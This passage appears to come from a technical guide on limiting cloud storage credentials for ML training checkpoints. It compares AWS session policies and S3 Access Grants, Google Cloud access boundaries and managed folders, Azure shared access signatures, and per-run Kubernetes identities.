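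The best fix is to switch the tool to Google's own storage library, which accepts a narrow token and can renew it. Cloud Storage also accepts access tokens on S3-style requests, so a tool that lets the user set the authorisation header could use one, as long as something refreshes it every hour. If neither is possible, the laboratory can give the tool a separate service account with access to only a few checkpoints and accept that its key will be permanent. An organisation policy can block HMAC requests, which stops anyone from using HMAC keys to bypass the broker.

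### How Azure signs a token

Azure's narrow tokens are shared access signatures (SAS). A SAS is a string of fields that a program adds to the address of a storage request, followed by a signature over those fields. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* covers the type that suits a broker, in which the signing key comes from an identity in Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity service:

1. An administrator gives the broker's identity a role with access to the checkpoints.
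2. The broker obtains an OAuth token from Entra ID and uses it to request a user delegation key from the storage account, the unit that contains Azure's containers.
3. It writes out the fields of the SAS: the permissions, the start and expiry times, the path of the resource, the identity behind the key, and some optional restrictions.
4. It computes a signature over these fields with the key and appends it.
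5. The job sends the SAS with each request. Azure checks the signature and then checks that the broker's identity still has the permission.

The signature is an HMAC, a checksum that nobody can produce without the key. If a job changes `runs/r101` to `runs/r102` in its SAS, the checksum no longer matches and Azure refuses the request. The holder gets only the permissions that both the SAS fields and the broker's identity allow. The broker performs step 4 on its machine, so it can sign any number of tokens with one key without calling Azure again, much as in Google's client-side exchange.

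Each SAS covers one container, directory or blob. Microsoft's *Directory scoped shared access signatures SAS generally available* (2021) announced directory scoping only for Data Lake Storage Gen2 accounts, which have real directories. On ordinary Blob Storage accounts, a broker had to issue either one token for the whole container or a separate token for every file. *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available* (despindola, 2026) announced in April 2026 that Microsoft had extended directory scoping to these accounts in all regions.

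For a directory, the issuer sets the resource type to `d` and states the depth, meaning the number of directory levels below the container. The laboratory's four jobs would need these tokens:

| Job | Path | Depth | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train r101 | `runs/r001/final` | 3 | `rl`: read and list |
| Train r101 | `runs/r101` | 2 | `rwl`: read, write and list |
| Evaluate one step of r101 | `runs/r101/step-5000` | 3 | `rl`: read and list |
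| Delete old steps of r101 | `runs/r101` | 2 | `dl`: delete and list |
| Publish r101 | `runs/r101/final` | 3 | `rl`: read and list |
| Publish r101 | `r101` in `lab-releases` | 1 | `w`: write |

The training job needs two tokens, and its code must use the right one for each path. The clean-up token also covers `final/`, because a SAS can't exclude a path. Avoiding this would take a separate token for each old step. Comparing 150 models would take either 150 tokens or one token for all of `runs`, which would also give access to the 49 independent runs.

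Microsoft's announcement leaves open whether a token for `runs/r10` also matches `runs/r101`. The depth field suggests that Azure compares whole directory names, which would prevent the match, but the test code in the post tries only the exact path and that path followed by `/test`. The laboratory should test the r10 case itself, or use run names of fixed width and forbid suffixes such as `-retry`. The same code signs its token with the account's shared key, although the post is about delegation keys, so an engineer who copies it will create a different and riskier kind of SAS.

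A SAS permits unencrypted HTTP unless the issuer sets an optional field that restricts it to HTTPS. Another optional field limits use to a range of public IP addresses, which may help protect against theft. Requests from the storage account's own region fail under this limit because they travel over private addresses. Most training clusters are probably in the same region as their checkpoints, and Microsoft recommends a virtual network for them instead.

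### Who can sign, and for how long

Any identity that can request a user delegation key can sign tokens that grant some or all of its own permissions. The right to request the key applies at the level of the storage account or above, and six built-in roles include it. One is Storage Blob Data Reader, which an administrator might give to an evaluation job without expecting the job to be able to issue credentials.

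The delegation key doesn't depend on the OAuth token used to obtain it, so an attacker who copies a short-lived token from such a job can request a key valid for up to seven days, then sign a SAS that lasts just as long. The laboratory can prevent this by giving jobs their roles on a container rather than on the account. Then only the broker needs the Storage Blob Delegator role, which grants the right to request keys.

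Every SAS signed with the key is also limited to seven days. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS for a container or blob with PowerShell* warns that a token with a later expiry still stops working when the key expires. A 30-day training job could run on five tokens, compared with 720 one-hour sessions on AWS, but a stolen token could be useful for a week. If the training code can renew tokens, the broker can set them to expire after an hour.

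An administrator can cut off a token early by revoking the storage account's user delegation keys, which invalidates every SAS signed with them, or, more slowly, by removing the signing identity's role. Azure caches both keys and roles, so neither method takes effect immediately. If one broker signs for the whole laboratory, both methods also disable the laboratory's other tokens. The sample code in Microsoft's *Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage Blobs* reuses a single key until it is due to expire, which is efficient but means the tokens can't be revoked separately. A laboratory that wants to cut off r101 alone would need a separate signing identity for that run. The broker can also include a correlation ID in each SAS, which Azure copies to the storage logs, so that the laboratory can trace how a stolen token was used.

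In February 2026 Microsoft began a public preview of SAS tokens that only one identity can use. The issuer writes the intended user's Entra ID into the token, and that user must sign in to Entra ID for it to work (ellievail, 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*). A token copied from a log file is then useless by itself. The .NET version of Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* for Azure's China regions already recommends the option without labeling it a preview.

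The binding's usefulness depends on the identities the jobs run under. If all the laboratory's jobs share one identity, r102's job could use a token stolen from r101. An attacker running code inside the r101 job could also sign in with that job's identity. The binding therefore protects best against misuse of tokens that have left the cluster.

### Account SAS and the storage account key

An older type, the account SAS, is signed with the storage account key, a permanent secret that gives full control of the account's data. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* says it can cover resources in one or more of Azure's storage services and allow operations such as creating and deleting whole containers. It can't be limited to one container, let alone one run, so an account SAS with read permission on blobs would let the evaluation job read every checkpoint in the account.

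A broker that issues these tokens must have the account key, as Microsoft's *Create service SAS* notes, and the tokens it signs have no seven-day limit. The only way to cancel an account SAS is to replace the account key, which breaks every other token and program that relies on that key. An account SAS with an expiry decades away exposed internal Microsoft data in a leak that became public in 2023.

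The account key can also sign a service SAS, which can be limited to a single container or blob, as a user delegation SAS can. But the issuer still has to keep the account key, and an attacker who breaks into the broker can copy it and sign their own tokens until someone replaces the key. An administrator can disallow account key authorisation in Azure, and a laboratory that has moved to delegation keys should do so.

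### Presigned URLs

Amazon S3 and Google Cloud offer a still narrower token, a web address containing a signature, which AWS calls a presigned URL and Google Cloud calls a signed URL. The signature covers one operation on one object, such as downloading `runs/r101/final/weights-00.bin`, and an expiry time of up to seven days. Anyone who has the address can perform that operation without an account at the cloud provider. An Azure SAS for a single blob works much the same way.

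A program signs the URL locally with a credential it already has, and the URL can do no more than that credential. On AWS, the r101 training job could sign URLs for any object its session policy covers, but they would stop working when its session expired. An attacker inside the job could send these URLs to an accomplice, but they would expose nothing the credential didn't. A job with a downscoped Google token can't sign URLs, because signing takes a service account's key or a call to a service outside Cloud Storage.

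Presigned URLs work well for delivering a single file. If the laboratory merges r101's final weights into one object for an outside evaluator, it can send a URL that expires in a few hours, and the evaluator never gets a credential for the bucket.

Signed URLs are a poor fit for sharded checkpoints because each file needs its own URL. Restoring the 7-billion-parameter model that Maurya and colleagues measured would take 156 URLs. For a run on 16,000 accelerators that writes one file per worker and saves 155 checkpoints a day, the MLCommons figure, the broker would have to sign about 2.5 million URLs a day for saving alone. It would also need every file's name in advance, and S3 requires a separate request for each part of a file over 5 GB. Most checkpoint libraries take a path and a credential rather than a list of URLs, so someone would have to rewrite the storage layer.

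### The methods compared

For a checkpoint with many files, the practical choices are an AWS session policy, a Google Credential Access Boundary and a directory-scoped user delegation SAS on Azure. The lifetimes in the table are maximums unless marked otherwise, and a broker can set shorter ones on all three clouds.

| Method | Scope | Lifetime | Revocation | Who can narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
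| AWS session policy | Any prefixes that fit in the policy; about 29 runs in the example | 12 hours, or 1 hour when one role assumes another | A deny on the role, which can pick out sessions by name and start time | Whoever calls AssumeRole |
| Google Cloud boundary | Ten rules, each with one bucket and an optional condition on names | Usually 1 hour | Removing the service account's role, which stops all its tokens | Whoever has the service account's full token; a narrow token can't be cut down again |
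| Azure user delegation SAS | One container, directory or blob | 7 days | Revoking the delegation keys or removing the signer's role; both can stop other jobs | Whoever can obtain a user delegation key |
| Azure account SAS | One or more whole storage services in the account | No fixed maximum | Replacing the account key | Whoever has the account key |
| Presigned or signed URL on S3 or Google Cloud | One operation on one object | 7 days, or until an AWS signer's temporary credential expires | Removing the signer's permission | Whoever has a credential that can sign |

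## Standing grants on prefixes

Session policies, boundaries and signed tokens all narrow a credential when someone issues it. A cloud provider can instead store a standing grant, a lasting record of which principal may use which prefix, and check requests against it. The administrator writes the grant once for each run, so nobody has to write a policy each time a job renews its credential.

Jobs that share a principal also share its standing grants. If all 200 runs use the shared `training` role, a grant to that role applies to every run. The examples below therefore assume that each run has its own role, such as `run-r101`.

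On AWS, the simplest standing grant is a statement in the bucket policy, which can be at most 20 KB according to AWS Fundamentals, an independent reference site. A statement that lets one role read and write one run takes about 176 characters, so the policy has room for roughly 115 of the laboratory's 200 runs. AWS's *Scaling data access with Amazon S3 Access Grants* recommends ordinary policies for small deployments and S3 Access Grants, a separate service, once the size limit becomes a concern.

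### How S3 Access Grants issues a credential

AWS's *S3 Access Grants concepts* sets out the sequence. For r101 it works like this:

1. An administrator creates an Access Grants instance, which is a container for grants.
2. The administrator registers a location and maps it to a role. A location can be a prefix, a bucket, or `s3://`, which stands for every bucket in the account's AWS Region. The role needs access to all the data in the location, and its trust policy lets the Access Grants service assume it.
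3. The administrator creates a grant, which names a grantee (`run-r101`), a scope (`lab-checkpoints/runs/r101/*`) and a permission level.
4. The training job, running as `run-r101`, calls an operation named GetDataAccess and states the prefix and level it wants.
5. The service looks for a grant that matches the request, and refuses if it finds none.
6. If it finds one, it assumes the location's role through AssumeRole, limits the session to the grant's scope and level, and returns the temporary credential.
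7. The job uses that credential for its S3 requests until it expires.

The call in step 4 could look like this:

```
aws s3control get-data-access \
  --target "s3://lab-checkpoints/runs/r101/*" \
  --permission READWRITE \
  --privilege Minimal \
  --duration-seconds 3600 \
  --audit-context "run=r101 job=7" \
  --account-id 111122223333
```

Unlike a job that calls AssumeRole for itself, a job that calls GetDataAccess can't leave out the restriction, because the service applies the grant. An attacker inside r101's job can request only what the grants to `run-r101` allow.

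This protection works only if `run-r101` has no other access to the data. AWS says a grantee needs only the `s3:GetDataAccess` permission, not direct permission to read objects. If the administrator adds grants but leaves an old bucket-wide policy on the role, the job can bypass Access Grants and read everything with its original credential. The location's role also needs protection because it can reach every run. AWS's *Register a location* shows a condition that makes the role's S3 permissions work only in credentials issued by Access Grants.

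The credential lasts an hour by default, but the caller can request any duration from 15 minutes to 12 hours. AWS's *GetDataAccess* doesn't mention the one-hour limit that applies when one role assumes another, presumably because the service makes the AssumeRole call itself.

The audit context is a free-text field of up to 2,048 characters that AWS copies into CloudTrail, its log of API calls. The caller can enter the job's name there, which is useful when several jobs share a run's role. But a compromised job can enter another job's name, so the grantee's identity in the same log is better evidence for an investigation.

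### Permission levels and deletion

A grant's level is READ, WRITE or READWRITE. The training job needs READ on `runs/r001/final/*` and READWRITE on `runs/r101/*`. Each call returns a credential for one grant, so the job holds two credentials and its code must pick the right one for each path, as with a SAS on Azure.

Grants have no separate permission level for deletion. In AWS's sample policy for the location's role, the write permissions include `s3:DeleteObject` and `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, so a training job with READWRITE could probably delete its whole run, including old versions. If the administrator removes those two permissions from the role, no credential from that location can delete anything, and the clean-up job needs to get delete access another way, such as an AssumeRole call with a session policy.

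The three levels don't suit the clean-up job well. It needs to list and delete checkpoints without reading them, but the sample policy groups listing with the read permissions. The laboratory should test whether WRITE includes listing. If it doesn't, the job would need READWRITE just to find the old checkpoints, and someone who stole its credential could copy the weights.

### Default and Minimal

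The caller also sets a privilege, which determines how much of the matching grant the credential covers. `Default` gives the credential the grant's whole scope, while `Minimal` limits it to the target the caller requested. The table applies the rules in AWS's *Request access to Amazon S3 data through S3 Access Grants* to the laboratory's bucket.

| Grants to the caller | Target requested | Privilege | What the credential covers |
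|---|---|---|---|
| `runs/*` | `runs/r101/*` | Default | All 200 runs |
| `runs/*` | `runs/r101/*` | Minimal | r101 |
| `runs/*` | `runs/r101/` | Minimal | Only an object named exactly `runs/r101/` |
| `runs/*` and `runs/r101/*` | `runs/r101/step-5000/*` | Default | r101 |
| `runs/r101/*` | `runs/r102/*` | Either | Nothing; the service refuses |

In the first row, an engineer who asks for access to r101 and gets it may not notice that the credential also works on the other 199 runs. The response includes the matched grant's scope, so the job's code can log the scope or stop if it is broader than expected. In the third row, the call succeeds, but the mistake shows up at once because no object has that name and the job can't load any checkpoint. A `Minimal` request for a single file must also set the target type to `Object`.

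`Minimal` is the better setting for a well-behaved job because it limits what someone can access by copying the credential from a log. It does nothing against an attacker who controls the job and can call GetDataAccess again with `Default`. That attacker can get anything the grant covers, so the laboratory should write a separate grant for each run instead of a single grant on `runs/*`.

The prefix in the grant's scope also needs a closing slash. AWS's *S3Control / Client / create_access_grant* gives the form as a bucket name, a slash and a prefix name followed directly by an asterisk. Entering `runs/r10` as the prefix therefore produces `runs/r10*` instead of the correct `runs/r10/*`.

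### How the service chooses between grants

A request can carry more than one identity. For example, a researcher may be signed in through the company directory while their notebook runs under a role. AWS's *Amazon S3 Access Grants simplify authentication* (2025) announced that the service considers each identity's grants, so callers no longer have to choose one.

If several grants match, AWS uses the one whose location is closest to the requested target. Between equally close grants, it prefers them in this order:

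1. A grant to the directory user.
2. A grant to one of the user's groups.
3. A grant to an attribute that the user's sign-in supplies, such as a department.
4. A grant to the role or other IAM identity, meaning one defined in the AWS account.

The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Grantee* lists users, groups and IAM identities but no attributes, so attribute-based grants may not be available there.

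Suppose the notebook's role has a READ grant on `runs/*` and the researcher has one on `runs/r101/*`. If she asks for a file from r101 with `Default`, she gets a credential for r101 alone, because her own grant is the closer match. If she asks for a file from r102, only the role's grant matches, and she gets a credential for all 200 runs. So a narrow grant doesn't limit a user whose session role has a broad one.

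A month-long training job that carries a researcher's directory identity could also lose access at its next renewal after she leaves the company. In some configurations, the service looks the user up in IAM Identity Center, AWS's directory service for staff accounts, and denies the request if it can't find the user, even if the role has a matching grant. To avoid this, training jobs should use a role alone.

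AWS's *S3 Access Grants limitations* gives these quotas, which AWS support can raise:

| Item | Quota |
|---|---|
| Instances | 1 per Region in each account |
| Locations | 1,000 per instance |
| Grants | 100,000 per instance |

The four jobs for r101 need six grants if each job has its own identity: two for training, one for evaluation, one for clean-up and two for publishing. For 200 runs, that is 1,200 grants, far below the quota of 100,000. If every checkpoint had its own grant, ten large runs would reach the quota in about 65 days at MLCommons's rate of 155 checkpoints a day per run. The laboratory can avoid this by creating a grant for only the checkpoint under evaluation and deleting the grant afterwards.

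An evaluation job that compares the 150 models fine-tuned from r001 would need 150 grants, 150 calls and 150 credentials. This is cumbersome, but it prevents the job from accessing the 49 independent runs, and an inline session policy can't fit that many prefixes.

### Access points, managed folders and role conditions

S3 Access Grants checks its record when it issues a credential. The other kinds of standing grant attach a rule to a resource or a principal's role, and the storage service checks that rule on every request.

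| Mechanism | What the rule attaches to | How it names r101 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 access point | A named entrance to one bucket | `accesspoint/r101/object/runs/r101/*` at the end of an ARN | 10,000 access points, which AWS can raise |
| Google Cloud managed folder | A prefix that ends in a slash | `runs/r101/` | 15 levels of nesting; 1,500 principals in each policy |
| Google Cloud IAM Condition | One role grant in the bucket's policy | `resource.name.startsWith(...)` with the full object path | 12 logical operators in a condition; 20 conditional grants of the same role to the same principal |
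| Azure role assignment condition | One role assignment, usually on a container | `blobs:path` with `StringStartsWith 'runs/r101/'` | 8 KB in a condition; 4,000 role assignments in a subscription |

The providers revise these limits, so a laboratory should check the current figures before designing around them.

**Access points.** An S3 access point gives a bucket an additional name with its own policy. The laboratory could create one for each run, and r101's job would send its requests to its own access point instead of to `lab-checkpoints`. *Restrictions and Limitations*, a copy of AWS's documentation, states that each access point belongs to exactly one bucket, so publishing r101 to `lab-releases` would require a second access point.

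An access point's policy governs only requests that go through it. If `run-r101` also has permission to read the bucket directly, the job can bypass the policy by using the bucket's own name. The administrator has to block direct requests, for example with a bucket policy that denies these roles any request that doesn't come through an access point. AWS adds that clients need a way to find the right access point and that the method suits access patterns that seldom change. Naming each access point after its run solves the first problem, but a laboratory that starts new runs every week has to keep creating access points.

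On Google Cloud, an administrator can turn a prefix into a managed folder and give it its own policy. The service account for r101 could have the Storage Object User role on `runs/r101/` and the Storage Object Viewer role on `runs/r001/final/`. A managed folder's name always ends in a slash, so a grant on `runs/r10/` can't also apply to `runs/r101/`. These roles also allow listing inside the folder, as long as the request specifies the folder as its prefix.

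A folder's policy can add access but can't remove it. If the service account has Storage Object Viewer on the whole bucket or project, the job can read every run regardless of the folder's policy. The administrator has to find and remove those broader grants first, and a grant on the project won't appear in the bucket's own policy.

An IAM Condition is an expression that must be true for a role grant to apply. It uses the same expression language as a Credential Access Boundary, but it limits the principal permanently instead of limiting one token. With 12 "or" operators, a condition can test 13 prefixes, so 12 conditional grants would cover all 150 fine-tuned models.

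List requests fail under a condition on object names, as they do under a boundary, so a managed folder is better for jobs that need to list objects. Conditions and managed folders both require uniform bucket-level access, a setting that turns off the older permissions on individual objects.

**Azure role conditions.** Azure attaches a condition to a role assignment, which is the record that gives a principal a role on a container or a storage account. This one limits which blobs the principal can read:

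```
(
  (
    !(ActionMatches{'Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/blobServices/containers/blobs/read'}
      AND NOT SubOperationMatches{'Blob.List'})
  )
  OR
  (
    @Resource[Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/blobServices/containers/blobs:path]
      StringStartsWith 'runs/r101/'
  )
)
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the first half is true for any action other than reading a blob. Azure tests the path only for reads and allows the role's other actions on any path. If the role also permits writing and deleting, r101's job can overwrite or delete all 200 runs, although it can read only one. The administrator has to write another clause for each of those actions. The clause for listing tests the prefix in the request, because a list request has no blob path.

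An administrator who tests the condition only by trying to read r102 will be correctly refused and may conclude that the condition works. The test also has to include write, delete and list requests. It should cover the account key too, since Azure doesn't check role assignments for requests that use it.

### Grants that outlive their runs

When r101 ends, its last temporary credential expires within hours, but its S3 access grants have no end date and stay until someone deletes them. Each of the 150 fine-tuning runs also leaves behind a READ grant on `runs/r001/final/*`, so after they have all finished, 150 unused roles can still read the base model. Anyone who can start a job under one of those roles can copy the model.

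Reusing a run's name makes this worse. If the laboratory deletes r101's checkpoints and later stores a different model under `runs/r101/`, the old grants apply to the new model. The same happens on Google Cloud, because a managed folder and its policy remain after the folder is emptied. A laboratory should never reuse a run's name.

The safest arrangement is to create and delete grants with the same software that registers runs:

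1. When a researcher registers r101, the software creates the role and its grants, and labels each grant with the run's name.
2. When training ends, it deletes the grants for writing and for reading the base model. The publishing job keeps READ on `runs/r101/final/*` until it has finished.
3. Every night, it compares all existing grants with the register of active runs and deletes any that have no run. This catches the grants left over when step 2 failed.

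AWS CloudFormation, which creates and deletes groups of resources from a template, supports access grants as a resource type. The laboratory could keep one template for each run, and deleting the run's group would delete its grants. CloudFormation replaces a grant when its tags change, so tags should hold fixed facts, such as the run's name, rather than its current status.

The software that creates grants must be at least as well protected as the jobs' credentials. Anyone who controls it can grant any role access to any run, and such a grant keeps working until somebody notices it.

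Deleting an S3 access grant doesn't revoke credentials already issued under it. AWS's *DeleteAccessGrant* says the grantee "will no longer have access to the S3 data" after deletion, but this is true only once those credentials expire. In *Temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant*, a question on AWS's support forum, a user deleted a grant halfway through a one-hour credential's lifetime and could still list and read objects until the hour was up. This is one user's report, but it is consistent with AWS's rule that nobody can cancel a temporary credential before it expires.

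The same user had also revoked the sessions of the role that received the grant, without effect. One answer recommends adding an explicit deny to that role. This is probably wrong, because the credential belongs to a session of the location's role, and AWS evaluates the policies of the location's role. A deny on the location's role should work, but it would cut off every run unless it applied only to r101's sessions. Access Grants sets a source identity on sessions that it issues to roles, so the laboratory may be able to find the value for r101's sessions in CloudTrail and use it to limit the deny. In an emergency, a bucket policy that denies all access to `runs/r101/*` is simpler and affects only the jobs that use r101. It wouldn't protect the base model, which r101's second credential can still read.

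The same delay can hide a mistake. If the software wrongly decides that a paused run has ended and deletes its grants, a job that resumes with a 12-hour credential keeps saving checkpoints until the credential expires, and then fails. The deletion may be half a day old by then, and an engineer looking for the cause has to know to check for it.

The other mechanisms can have an end date. A Google Cloud IAM Condition can require that the current time is before a given date, and AWS access point policies and Azure role conditions can include similar tests. Access then lapses even if the clean-up software never runs, although the expired rule still counts towards the provider's limits. Training often overruns, and a job that loses access mid-run can't save its next checkpoint, so the registering software should extend the date automatically while the run is active.

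## One identity for each run

A grant to `run-r101` protects r101's checkpoints only if r101's jobs, and no others, run as that role. To link jobs to roles on AWS, a lab can create a role for every run, share one role whose policy fills in the prefix from session tags, or share one role and store each run's session policy in the cluster.

All three build on identities that Kubernetes already provides. Kubernetes starts programs in pods, groups of one or more containers on the same machine. A large training job consists of many pods. Each pod runs under a Kubernetes service account, an identity inside the cluster that is separate from a Google Cloud service account. Every Kubernetes service account belongs to a namespace, a named division of the cluster.

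On EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes service, a feature called Pod Identity connects these service accounts to roles. As AWS (2025) describes it, the process has three steps:

1. An administrator creates an association, which maps one service account in one namespace to one role.
2. When a pod starts under that service account, EKS sets environment variables that direct AWS's libraries to an agent on the same machine.
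3. EKS assumes the role, and the agent gives the pod a temporary credential and later renews it.

A service account can have only one role at a time, and a cluster can hold up to 5,000 associations.

### A role for every run

With per-run roles, the software that registers r101 creates a role, a namespace, a service account and an association. The role's own policy contains the statements from the earlier r101 session policy. The credential isn't issued from a broad role, so a job that takes control of its own credential requests still can't reach r102. Revoking the role's sessions affects only r101.

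A role's policies can hold much more text than a session policy. AWS allows 10,240 characters of inline policy for each role, plus 20 managed policies of 6,144 characters each. Permission to read and list the final checkpoints of all 150 models fine-tuned from r001 takes about 10,350 characters, which fits in two managed policies.

The role should also refuse pods from other runs, in case someone creates an association with the wrong role. EKS labels each session with the pod's namespace and service account, and AWS's *Create IAM role with trust policy required by EKS Pod Identity* (2026) shows how a trust policy can check those labels:

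```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "aws:RequestTag/kubernetes-namespace": "r101",
    "aws:RequestTag/kubernetes-service-account": "train"
  }
}
```

The main limit on this design is the number of roles an AWS account can have, which is 1,000 by default and 10,000 at most. AWS automatically approves requests up to the maximum within a few minutes. The March 2026 announcement *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* gives the quota as 5,000, which was the maximum until AWS doubled it on 5 May (AWS, 2026).

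If each run had only one role, r101's clean-up job could read the weights, because the training job needs that permission. Separate roles for training, evaluation, clean-up and publishing avoid this but require four times as many roles. The laboratory's 200 runs would need 800, leaving 200 of the default quota for everything else in the account. Deleting the roles of finished runs makes room for new ones, because the quota counts only existing roles.

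On Google Cloud, the equivalent is one service account per run. Google Cloud now says only that the quota for service accounts varies between projects and that an administrator can look it up in the console. A reply to the user easy-reports on Google's community forum gave the earlier default as 100 per project. A project that still has that quota would need an increase to give each of the 200 runs its own service account.

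### Filling in the prefix from session tags

AWS lists six session tags that EKS attaches to each Pod Identity session by default. The example values below are for a pod that trains r101.

| Tag | Example value | Can it identify the run? |
|---|---|---|
| `eks-cluster-arn` | The cluster's ARN | No, every run in the cluster has the same value |
| `eks-cluster-name` | `lab-cluster` | No, for the same reason |
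| `kubernetes-namespace` | `r101` | Yes, if each run has its own namespace |
| `kubernetes-service-account` | `train` | Only if each run has its own service account name |
| `kubernetes-pod-name` | `r101-train-0` | Not safely, because whoever creates the pod can choose its name |
| `kubernetes-pod-uid` | A generated identifier | No, it changes with every pod |

One role can then serve many runs if its policy uses a tag in place of the run's name. HackerNoon gives a policy of this kind for separating a company's customers. Adapted to the laboratory's bucket, it reads:

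```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/runs/${aws:PrincipalTag/kubernetes-namespace}/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": {
          "s3:prefix": "runs/${aws:PrincipalTag/kubernetes-namespace}/*"
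        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

When a pod in namespace `r101` makes a request, AWS replaces each variable with `r101`, so the pod can reach only `runs/r101/`. HackerNoon's version also allows `s3:DeleteObject`, which a training job doesn't need.

EKS can't add custom tags to a session, which rules out the simpler option of a tag called `run`. An administrator can put a custom tag on the role itself, but every run that shares the role would then have the same value. The laboratory therefore has to give each run its own namespace or service account name.

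A namespace is the better choice because Kubernetes lets an administrator set permissions for each namespace separately. The service account can then indicate the kind of job. Namespace `r101` could contain service accounts called `train`, `evaluate`, `clean` and `publish`, each associated with a role shared across runs. The clean-up role's policy could allow deletion only under `runs/${aws:PrincipalTag/kubernetes-namespace}/step-*`, so clean-up jobs couldn't delete `final/` in any run.

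The policy above doesn't let r101 read its base model. Adding `runs/r001/final/*` to the shared training role would fix that, but it would also give the 49 independent runs access to r001. So the laboratory needs a second training role for the models fine-tuned from r001, and another each time it adopts a new base model. The evaluation job is also hard to confine to one checkpoint. A service account named `step-5000` could supply the last part of the prefix, but then every checkpoint would need its own association. At 155 checkpoints a day, a single run would use up the cluster's 5,000 associations in about 32 days unless something deleted the old ones.

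AWS's sample policy compares session tags with object tags rather than object names. This could handle irregular sharing, but every file in a checkpoint would need the right tag. Anyone who could change those tags could also change who can read the files, so HackerNoon's design denies retagging after upload.

### Who may set the tags

S3 relies on the tags in the session, so anyone who can choose their own tags can choose which run to access. With Pod Identity, EKS sets the tags, and the role's trust policy must allow EKS to use the `sts:TagSession` action. If an administrator also lets engineers assume the shared role for debugging and grants them `sts:TagSession`, an engineer could start a session tagged `kubernetes-namespace=r102` and read r102.

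The trust policy for a shared role should therefore let only the EKS service assume the role. If other callers need it, the policy can use AWS conditions to limit which tag keys and values they may pass. The laboratory must also restrict who can create namespaces and associations, because anyone who can create both can obtain a session with any namespace tag they choose.

Outside Pod Identity, a laboratory can set its own session tags. A service that calls AssumeRole can tag r101's session with `run=r101` and `base=r001`, and one policy can cover both `runs/${aws:PrincipalTag/run}/*` and `runs/${aws:PrincipalTag/base}/final/*`. This gives each fine-tuning run access to its own base model without a separate role for each base. An identity provider can also put the tags in a signed token that a job exchanges for AWS credentials. A tag holds only one value, so a run that combines two earlier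 models needs a second base tag.

### Storing a session policy with the association

The feature that AWS announced in March 2026 adds a `policy` field to the association. When EKS assumes the shared role for a pod, it applies this text as the session policy. The laboratory could set up r101's training jobs like this:

```
aws eks create-pod-identity-association \
  --cluster-name lab-cluster \
  --namespace r101 \
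  --service-account train \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/training \
  --policy file://r101-train.json \
  --disable-session-tags
```

The file can contain the r101 session policy from earlier, including its statement for the base model. Unlike a tag-filled policy, a stored policy can list any prefixes the run needs. A job can't omit the policy, because EKS makes the AssumeRole call.

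The usual limit of 2,048 characters applies, so the policy has room for about 29 runs. The field accepts only inline text, so the laboratory can't use the ARNs of managed policies to save space. The evaluation job that compares 150 models still needs its own role. EKS tests the policy with STS when the administrator creates the association, so a policy that is too large fails then instead of when the job starts.

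Session tags have to be off because AWS doesn't allow them together with a stored policy. As a result, CloudTrail no longer records the tags, which would have helped an investigator identify the pod behind a session. The role's trust policy also can't check the pod's namespace, because the AssumeRole request no longer includes it. If someone creates an association with the shared role and forgets the `policy` field, the trust policy can't block the request, and the pod gets access to all 200 runs.

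AWS's walkthrough creates the association without a policy and adds one afterwards to show the difference. A laboratory that copied those steps would leave a gap in which a new pod could get the full role. Pods can also keep receiving credentials with the old permissions for up to ten seconds after an update.

Credentials that EKS has already issued keep their old permissions until they expire, so an administrator who removes a prefix because of a suspected theft still has to add an explicit deny.

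A new association can also take several seconds to take effect. AWS's *CreatePodIdentityAssociation* advises against creating or changing associations in code that an application relies on to stay available. EKS sets the environment variables for a pod only if its service account has an association, so a pod that starts too early may have no credential or may use the machine's. The laboratory should create the association when a researcher registers the run, well before the first job starts.

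### Direct grants on Google Cloud

Google Cloud can grant access directly to a Kubernetes service account, without an intermediate Google Cloud service account. *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes how this works on GKE, Google Cloud's managed Kubernetes service. A metadata server on each machine intercepts the pod's request for a credential and gets a signed token from Kubernetes that identifies the pod's service account. The server then exchanges the signed token for an access token that lasts an hour by default.

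The administrator names the Kubernetes identity in the policy on a bucket or managed folder. For r101's training jobs, the identity is:

```
principal://iam.googleapis.com/projects/123456789012/locations/global/workloadIdentityPools/lab-project.svc.id.goog/subject/ns/r101/sa/train
```

This principal would replace r101's service account in the policies of the two managed folders. The design resembles per-run roles on AWS but doesn't use up the service account quota.

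If a cluster has more than 3,000 Kubernetes service accounts, the metadata server on a machine may use so much memory that Kubernetes terminates it, and pods on that machine can't get new tokens until it recovers. Each policy can also name only 1,500 principals, so the policy on `runs/r001/final/` can list at most 1,500 fine-tuning runs individually. A single entry can cover a whole namespace, but then every run in that namespace can read the folder.

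The metadata server takes a few seconds to accept requests from a new pod. A resumed job that tries to load its checkpoint immediately may fail to authenticate, and should retry if it does.

### Names that repeat across clusters

Namespace names are unique only within a cluster, so two clusters can each have one called `r101`. If both use the same tag-filled role on AWS, their jobs get the same access to S3, and either run can overwrite the other's checkpoints. The better fix is to keep one register of run names for all clusters and refuse duplicates. Adding the cluster's name to the prefix, using `eks-cluster-name`, would also separate the runs, but a run that moved to another cluster would then lose access to its earlier checkpoints.

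On AWS, each cluster needs its own association, so creating an `r101` namespace in another cluster isn't enough to gain access. Google Cloud has no such step, and all GKE clusters in a project share one pool of identities by default. A grant to service account `train` in namespace `r101` therefore applies in all of them. If a team with its own test cluster in the project creates that namespace and service account, its pods can read r101.

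Google recommends placing clusters that don't trust each other in separate projects. This doesn't help if the clusters belong to the same fleet, Google's term for a group managed together, and use its default identity pool. Identities with the same name then match across projects, as Google Cloud's *Reduce identity sameness risks in multi-tenant fleets* explains. The page recommends letting only trusted users create namespaces and service accounts, and describes separate identity pools for clusters with different levels of trust.

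### Names reused after deletion

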